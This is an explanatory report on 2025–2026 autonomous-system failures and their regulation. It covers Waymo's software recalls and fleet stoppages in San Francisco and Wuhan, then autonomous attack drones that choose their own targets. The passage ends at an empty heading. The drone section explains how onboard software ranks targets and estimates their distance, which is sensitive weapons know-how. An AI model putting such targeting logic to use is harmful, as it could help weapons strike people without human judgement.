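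On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for testing and for carrying passengers. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas where construction workers were on foot or operating machinery. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, though the DMV has no authority there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company gave no date for resuming them.

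### How the two recalls compare

| | School buses | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Dates of the affected software | August to November 2025 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| What the software put first | Not blocking a priority vehicle | Avoiding other freeway hazards |
| Other cause given | None | Failing to recognise the roadworks |
| All cars updated by | 17 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
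| First reported recurrence | By 1 December 2025 | 5 November 2026 |

In both of Waymo's explanations, the software gave a usually worthwhile aim priority over a duty that should have come first. In one, the car swerved through cones to avoid a hazard ahead, and in the other it moved off to let a school bus through.

The school bus explanation is the better of the two because it is testable. It identifies one software release, the component that changed and the steps by which that change led to the violation. With the recorded data, an outside engineer could run the same encounters through the old and new software and check whether the cars remain stopped.

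Waymo wrote that its cars entered roadworks because they were giving priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes, since a car can detect the cones and still drive between them. Waymo's update was meant to improve both the cars' priorities and their perception, and to slow them down when they might be in roadworks. The company did not state how many of the 13 incursions it described came from each fault. The affected software goes back to 2022, which suggests a long-standing weakness that was discovered only once the cars were carrying passengers on freeways.

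Waymo precisely diagnosed and fixed one cause, but its cars were passing school buses again within two weeks, perhaps because the software could make the same mistake in more than one way. On 12 January, the car made the mistake in a different way, through the remote assistant.

Software recalls have clear advantages over traditional ones, which require owners to take their cars to a garage, something many never do. Waymo owns its cars and corrected all of them in 12 days. But Waymo itself also diagnosed the fault, wrote and tested the fix, and decided that it worked. NHTSA does not approve such software in advance, and updates can introduce faults, as the August 2025 release did.

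In May 2025, Waymo also reported collisions with chains and gates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. A year later, it filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), after an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit.

### Crash rates against human drivers

There were no collisions when Waymo's cars passed the school buses, so crash statistics do not include those incidents. Waymo does very well by those statistics. Its published comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026.

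| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. Waymo's researchers adjust them to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raise the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of those are never reported to police. Crashes are counted regardless of who was at fault. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

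Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but others have found the same pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars with modern driver aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

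Part of the difference in injuries arises because robotaxis often drive empty, while a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. In the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo still has an advantage, since property damage claims fell almost as far as injury claims, but empty cars make the injury percentages look somewhat better than the driving alone would justify.

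Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars could produce this ratio by braking so abruptly that other drivers run into them, but Jang saw no sign of this in the data, and the driverless cars in these crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still.

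Two other limits apply directly to the school bus and roadworks cases. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers there. The figures combine years of driving by many versions of the software. Koopman argued that if the school bus behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the miles driven before then had not predicted it. Waymo's recall form supports that, at least for the violations that began with the August release.

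A reader of Koopman's article objected that rare violations may be acceptable if the cars prevent many more deaths and injuries. The objection has some merit in Austin, where, by Waymo's figures, human drivers have about six times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. Had Waymo paused during school hours, many of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. But Waymo could have kept nearly all of the safety benefit by steering its cars away from buses or putting safety drivers in them for a few weeks, so the cars' good average record, though a reason to keep them running, is a weak reason to leave a known fault without safeguards.

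### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h), according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo car braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

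Waymo responded much better than Cruise had. A remote assistant, again in Novi, called the emergency services, and the car stayed where it was until the assistant directed it to the kerb. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day.

The car was within the speed limit, so the open question is whether it should have been going more slowly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists what was around it: other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, at the hour when parents drop off their children. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed $v$:

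$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With firm braking of $a = 8$ m/s², a car needs 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, 2.8 metres from 15 mph and 1.2 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. When a child appears a few metres ahead, those differences can determine whether the car hits the child. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the speed at impact or the distance at which the car could first detect the girl, so it does not show whether a slower car would have missed her. A human driver at the same 17 mph would probably have braked later and hit her harder.

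### One error per million miles

Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company had put more cars on the road, although the rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Any software fault can likewise cause more incidents as a fleet grows, even if it causes fewer per mile.

Suppose a fault leads a car to make one dangerous mistake per million miles on average. At that rate, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would make the mistake about once in 77 years. Waymo says its fleet drives over four million miles a week, so the fleet would make it about four times a week, or 200 times a year. If the mistakes happened independently, the chance of a week without one would be $e^{-4}$, or about 2%.

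Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027. If each car drives as far as it does now, the same fault would occur about 20 times a week instead of four. To keep it at four, Waymo's engineers would have to cut its rate per mile to a fifth.

Testing before release would probably miss it. The chance that the mistake shows up at least once in $n$ million miles of testing is

$$1 - e^{-n}$$

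California requires a company to test for 50,000 miles at each stage before it can offer driverless rides. For a mistake that happens once per million miles, the expected number in that distance is $n = 0.05$, which gives a 5% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the company would need three million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in less than a week of normal service. Simulation can fill some of the gap, but only for situations that engineers think to simulate. Rare faults are therefore likely to appear first during public service, soon after an update. Waymo dates the first known case of its school bus fault to 22 September, about a week after the faulty release had reached most of the fleet.

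Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than the example assumes. School buses load children only at certain hours, and one set of cones can lead every car that reaches it to make the same mistake, as happened seven times on 18 May.

### California's 2026 rules

Until April 2026 the California DMV could punish a robotaxi company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). New rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let the department instead limit the number of cars, where and when they drive, their speed and the weather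 they drive in, or require a person on board. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem.

The freeway ban was a restriction of this kind, since Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. The DMV imposed the ban six days after the Burlingame incursion, whereas Cruise's suspension took three weeks. Part of that delay came from the dispute over what Cruise had disclosed, but officials can also act sooner when a sanction does not shut down a whole business.

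Since 1 July 2026, the rules have also allowed a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law to issue its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, a kind of traffic ticket. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer usually leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a risk of injury.

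A notice carries no set penalty. A person who collects tickets pays fines and eventually loses their licence, but the Assembly's staff found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. Koopman has proposed a points system that would force robotaxi companies to stand down after repeated violations. The police also do not have to send the DMV a copy of a notice. A company that fails to forward one can lose its permit, but only if the DMV learns that the notice exists. Relying on companies to report their own notices is risky, given that Cruise failed to fully disclose a 2023 pedestrian crash to regulators.

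Remote assistants now need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign, and they must be able to immobilise a car. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of officials closing an area, direct their cars to leave it. These deadlines matter most in stoppages like the one during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Companies must also keep sending their crash reports to the state if the federal reporting order lapses.

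None of this applies in Texas or Georgia, where the school bus violations took place. Austin's school district documented 20 violations in just over three months but could not make Waymo pause its service.

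## Whole robotaxi fleets that stopped at once, 2025–2026

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. On 31 March 2026 about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads. Both were correlated failures, in which many machines fail at once because they share software, a network or a supplier. Designers intended a single car that cannot handle a situation to stop and wait for help, and the cars in both cities did roughly that.

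### San Francisco: waiting for an answer

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, a precaution that dates from the company's early service, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The car waits until somebody answers.

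The most detailed account is Waymo's (2026) filing of 30 January, which answers questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out from noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm the cars' requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day in most of the city. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

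Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is the number of stops, about two per car. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a stationary vehicle ahead. In over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 by the authority's count.

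Waymo employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The arithmetic does not clearly show that this was too few. The cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If every crossing had needed a confirmation, and all had fallen between noon and 6 pm, the assistants would have received about 19 requests a minute, or one each every three and a half minutes with all 70 on duty. Fewer were probably working at any one time, they had other cities to serve, and the requests came in a burst. Still, headcount may not be the whole explanation. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, days after the blackout, that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity, which can make delays spiral.

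Even a well-run queue deteriorates quickly once demand passes capacity. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and assistants can answer them at a lower rate $\mu$, then after a time $t$ a new request has to wait about

$$\frac{(\lambda - \mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt answer. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of service, 275 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help waits about 14 minutes for an answer. The stalled cars also hold up others, which may then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants would have to free those cars in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

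The worst consequences were for emergency crews, who were obstructed by at least three Waymo cars, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Waymo's January filing had mentioned only two cars that crews moved by hand, and the company declined to "speculate" about the crews' experience.

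There is no public figure for how long passengers were stuck. The commission asked whether anyone was in the stopped cars, and Waymo replied by describing its general procedure, which is to tell riders to stay belted in but let them leave if they choose. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption but would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

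Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the blackout, with some justification. Police had to direct traffic by hand, the city told residents to stay at home, and rail services were cut back. But human drivers, unlike the robotaxis, do not depend on answers from the same small group of people to get through a dark junction.

### Wuhan: stopped on the ring road

The stops in Wuhan began at 8.57 pm, according to a police statement quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Cars stood in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer estimated that 100 or more cars had stopped, GDN Online reported. Several cars were hit from behind and there was widespread congestion, but the police recorded no injuries. Accounts from Wuhan do not mention blocked ambulances or fire engines.

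One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road and that customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. Other passengers got no useful help from the SOS button and had to wait for the traffic police, according to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days after the event.

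The same commentary gives the most specific explanation, but names no source for it. It states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Some other evidence fits this explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a broken link to the company's back-end system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message also fits, as does the fact that Lu's car could evidently still drive once somebody responded.

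Police attributed the stoppage only to a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had published details, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The lost link is therefore unconfirmed, though it is the most likely explanation. Passengers would have seen much the same thing if a server had crashed or the cars had been sent a faulty command. It is also unclear why only about 100 cars stopped. Baidu had more than 500 in the city, according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*, though many of the others may have been off the road at that hour.

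Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes both stoppages to centralised cloud systems. This explanation fits Wuhan better than San Francisco, where Waymo reported slow responses but no loss of connection. A backup mobile network might have kept Baidu's cars moving, but it would not have shortened Waymo's queue.

### When a safe stop stops being safe

Level 4 cars must reach a "minimal risk condition" unaided, which can mean anything from parking at a depot to halting in a traffic lane. Smith has argued for four years that the SAE standard should set a minimum quality for the stops that count. In his view, if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3.

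Stopping is usually the right choice for a single car that cannot work out what to do. A stationary car can't run anyone over, other drivers can go around it, and somebody will soon come to move it. These advantages shrink as more cars stop. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but a second beside it blocks all traffic in that direction.

When many cars stop at once, there are also too few recovery crews. If a city has ten tow trucks and each takes half an hour to clear a car, a single stopped car obstructs traffic for half an hour. If 100 cars stop, the trucks clear ten every half hour, and the last ones wait five hours. The cars obstruct traffic for a combined 275 hours, so 100 times as many cars cause 550 times as much obstruction.

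A planner that gives stopping a fixed low penalty underestimates the harm of a mass stop, because the harm depends on how many other cars are stopping at the same moment. A car that has lost its connection may be unable to tell. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, a Korean analysis (김, 2026), reports that the Chinese technology site 36Kr similarly said of Wuhan that a safe stop can be correct for each car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

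Zhu says cars in this position should pull over to the roadside, which would have spared Lu most of the danger. But doing this safely requires good judgement on board, since Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

### The same average and a different worst day

Take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 0.001 chance of breaking down on any given day. The expected number of breakdowns is

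$$1000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

a day, whatever causes them. If the cars fail independently, the probability of exactly $k$ breakdowns in a day is close to

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

so about 37% of days have none and another 37% have one. Six or more happen about once in four and a half years. The chance of 100 or more on the same day is around one in $10^{160}$, which for practical purposes means never.

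Now suppose all the breakdowns come from one shared cause, such as a cloud service that fails on one day in a thousand and stops every car. Each car still has a 0.001 chance of stopping on any given day, and the expected number of stopped cars is still one a day.

| | Independent faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breakdowns per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no breakdown | 37% | 99.9% |
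| Standard deviation | 1 | 32 |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

The second fleet looks better on 999 days out of 1,000, but over ten years it has a 97% chance of at least one day when every car stops.

Real fleets lie between the two columns. For $n$ cars that each fail with probability $p$, and whose failures have a correlation $\rho$ between any two cars, the variance of the daily count is

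$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of 0.1 between stoppages makes the variance in the number of stopped cars about 100 times as large as it would be with no correlation. That correlation could arise if nine tenths of each car's risk came from its own faults and one tenth from a cause that stops the whole fleet. The whole fleet would then stop about once in 27 years, and making each car's own parts more reliable would not prevent it.

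The Wuhan incident resembled the shared-cause column, although only part of the fleet stopped. In San Francisco, the blackout made every car more likely to need help at the same time, and reliance on a shared pool of assistants linked the cars' failures more closely. A hostile command to the fleet could have the same effect as an accidental fault. Robotaxi safety is usually measured by average rates per car or per mile, which are almost no help in assessing the risk that many cars will fail at once.

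Koopman called the San Francisco stoppage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He and the engineering professor Missy Cummings want operators to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, so that they must prove they can handle large-scale failures. In a Reuters analysis reposted by LexisNexis (2025), Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and warned that an earthquake would have been worse. A size threshold makes sense because a shared fault that would be a nuisance if it stopped 20 cars may close a city's main roads if it stops 2,000.

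### China's freeze and its new standard

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the stoppage. In April three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators also stopped issuing new permits. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, but Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

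The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, according to The Star. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In early July, Wuhan residents began filming Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers, but ifeng wrote on 9 July that most of the cars were still parked under covers.

The more lasting change is a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems. A June 2026 draft required a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to ifeng. Under the proposal as it stood in April, remote staff could still help after a collision or malfunction, or when a passenger asked, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan.

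China issued the final version of its mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard sets requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and that a Baidu subsidiary was among the companies that helped to draft it. Under the June draft, models already approved had until August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

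If the rule works, a lost connection will no longer be enough to strand a fleet in traffic. The rule won't prevent stoppages from other shared causes, such as a faulty software update that reaches every car. Shanghai has added a safeguard for test and demonstration cars that applies whatever the cause of a stoppage. Since 30 October, operators there have had to send staff to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo had about 43 cars for each of its 70 assistants, although their job is not to supervise cars continuously.

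### California's response

California did not suspend Waymo or freeze permits after the blackout. The utilities commission sent its questions 17 days later, and Waymo answered that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its rule-making. In May, at the request of the commission's staff, Waymo supplied more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to a letter from CPUC (2026). The dispatcher's 53-minute wait would now break the state's 30-second limit, which took effect in July.

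Waymo made the main technical changes itself. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where a wrong decision could cause a crash. According to KQED, Waymo said its cars had made the 7,000 crossings without incident. That is encouraging, but the record is short. Even if the true rate were one crash in 2,300 crossings, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 7,000. People had also confirmed some of those crossings.

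San Francisco's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not promise that at the March hearing. The city could not require it because state agencies hold most of the power over robotaxis.

China acted faster and more broadly, but it also held back companies whose cars had not stopped. California let the service continue, which was easier to justify because Waymo had identified the bottleneck and the blackout was unusual. California also got more information made public. Waymo first claimed its stoppage figures were confidential, then released them voluntarily, so outsiders can compare its explanation with the number of cars and stops. Baidu has published nothing comparable about Wuhan, so a rival that relies on a similar cloud link cannot learn from the public record what to fix.

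## Attack drones that choose their own targets, and the talks on banning them

Unlike a robotaxi, an attack drone is supposed to destroy things, so what matters after a strike is who or what chose the target. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was steering it and that its software was due to pick the final target. In November, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on such weapons, and settled for something weaker.

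Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many attack drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot watches live video and decides what to hit. In others, the pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last part of its flight. The Geneva dispute is about weapons whose software also chooses the target.

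### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is a New York Times report by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model that looks like a toy aeroplane. Its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, using stored images of the terrain to follow landmarks. Once it got close, the software was to find the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, which it had been trained to recognise.

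The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that it failed to get round a building near the station. It hit a wall and exploded, and the shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026) reports that Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds.

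People chose the city, the station and the kinds of object to attack, and the drone chose only among the objects it found there. Under the laws of war, a petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. If the attack was unlawful, people probably made the unlawful choice before the launch.

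A mistake in recognising targets does not seem to have caused the deaths either. The drone came down where it did because it steered badly, and a piloted drone can also hit a wall. But without a radio link, nobody had a last chance to call off the attack. A pilot with live video might have seen Bubynets running and turned the drone away, although operators who had picked a petrol station as the target might not have cared.

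A person chooses the target for an ordinary Molniya. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how these drones are usually guided. The operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a patch of contrast and movement in the camera image, even if the radio link drops. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. A drone that looks for propane tanks needs software that sorts objects into categories, and therefore a better computer. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a Jetson Orin, a small module from the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, so the computer may have doubled the price, but the drone was still very cheap for a weapon. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of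 the larger Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone.

### How strong the evidence is

*NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, sets out the Ukrainian evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The data on the module from the attack was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

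Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. The missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone on a preprogrammed route would not need one either. The computer could have run recognition software, but matching terrain images also takes computing power. The code is the only direct evidence about who chose the target, and only Ukraine's experts and officials have described it.

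Outside sources have confirmed only the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two unexploded drones. The reporters photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine also has an interest in the story because it wants Western governments to stop such components from reaching Russia.

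The Ukrainian account is more believable because CSIS reports the same change in another Russian drone, the V2U, which also carries a Jetson Orin. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other outside link, so Russian engineers had evidently decided that the drone could operate without a pilot.

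CSIS also describes an incident from May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as the drones' decision, but V2Us captured over the following two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected the group. The same study mentions civilian casualties from V2Us, yet Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Presumably Zaporizhzhia is better documented than the earlier cases, though the evidence is still much weaker than what American investigators had for the Uber crash in Tempe. Very likely no pilot was flying the Zaporizhzhia drone. Its software was probably choosing the target, but this has not been proven for that particular aircraft.

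### Claims from Libya and Bakhmut

The evidence for two other cases is weaker. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, against retreating troops in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area and then dives into a target. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that any particular attack happened that way. Nobody has confirmed any deaths in the Libyan case, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026).

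The second claim comes from Ukraine. In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist published an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, of a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The operators received no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the attack was judged to have hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

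There is no recording of the attack. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* (2026) adds that a military unit carried out the test and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it. Soldiers and trucks near Bakhmut were also under fire from artillery and piloted drones, so finding them destroyed does not prove what destroyed them. Kokhanovskyy also has something to gain. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Small Wars Journal, Kokhanovskyy wants that rule changed and is building an interceptor system with 64 drones.

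The claim is more credible because Kokhanovskyy was describing something that appears to conflict with his government's policy, and did so at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed it. An officer who had no part in the test told New Scientist that his own regiment always keeps an operator in control, but other units may not. Ukraine has meanwhile openly gone further. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said in July 2026 that it had been testing a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

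If the Bakhmut test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, its drones had much more discretion than the one in Zaporizhzhia. Their operators chose a stretch of the front and let the software choose what to attack there. The laws of war protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An instruction to destroy whatever the drone finds can be lawful only if none of these people are in the area, and the operators had no way to check once the drones had switched to autonomous mode.

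### How a drone ranks its targets

A trial in Sweden in January 2026 is much better documented, though no one was in danger. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors flew a drone running software from Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, over a snow-covered range at Karlskoga. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds and finished in under 320.

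People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not need to step in. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone kept a continuous connection. The trial therefore showed that the software could manage without help, but did not test it under jamming.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the company's system works, using a winter test at the same site that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. A small recognition model examines 30 camera images a second and labels what it finds. The software then estimates how far away each object is from how large it looks. If an object has a true width $W$ and takes up $w$ pixels in an image from a camera with focal length $f$, also in pixels, its distance is

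$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

The software looks up $W$ from the object's label rather than measuring it with the camera, so a wrong label also puts the object in the wrong place. With $f = 1000$, an object 14 pixels wide is 500 metres away if it is a seven-metre armoured vehicle, and 250 metres away if it is a tractor half that size. To reduce smaller errors, the software averages many estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. Scaleout reports that the averaged position came within one or two metres of the real target.

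Next, a formula scores everything the drone has detected, based on the object's class, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the model is. The drone heads for the object with the highest score. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. When it finds the target, it steers towards it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second.

The company has not published the weights in its formula, but a simple invented version shows a risk in any ranking of this kind. In this version, an object's score is its military value multiplied by the model's confidence in the label. A missile launcher has a value of 10 and a lorry 3. An object labelled a launcher with 40% confidence scores 4, while one labelled a lorry with 95% confidence scores 2.85. The drone attacks the first object, which is probably not a launcher. Engineers can prevent this by setting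 a minimum confidence that an object must reach before it enters the ranking. When they choose that minimum, long before the flight, they are deciding whom the weapon may hit by mistake.

Drones no longer need advanced AI to choose targets on board. The recognition model in the February account was a small one that anyone can download, and it ran on a computer that hobbyists can buy. By contrast, TechSpot reports that the startup Scout AI has used large general-purpose models to plan and carry out a test attack.

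### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

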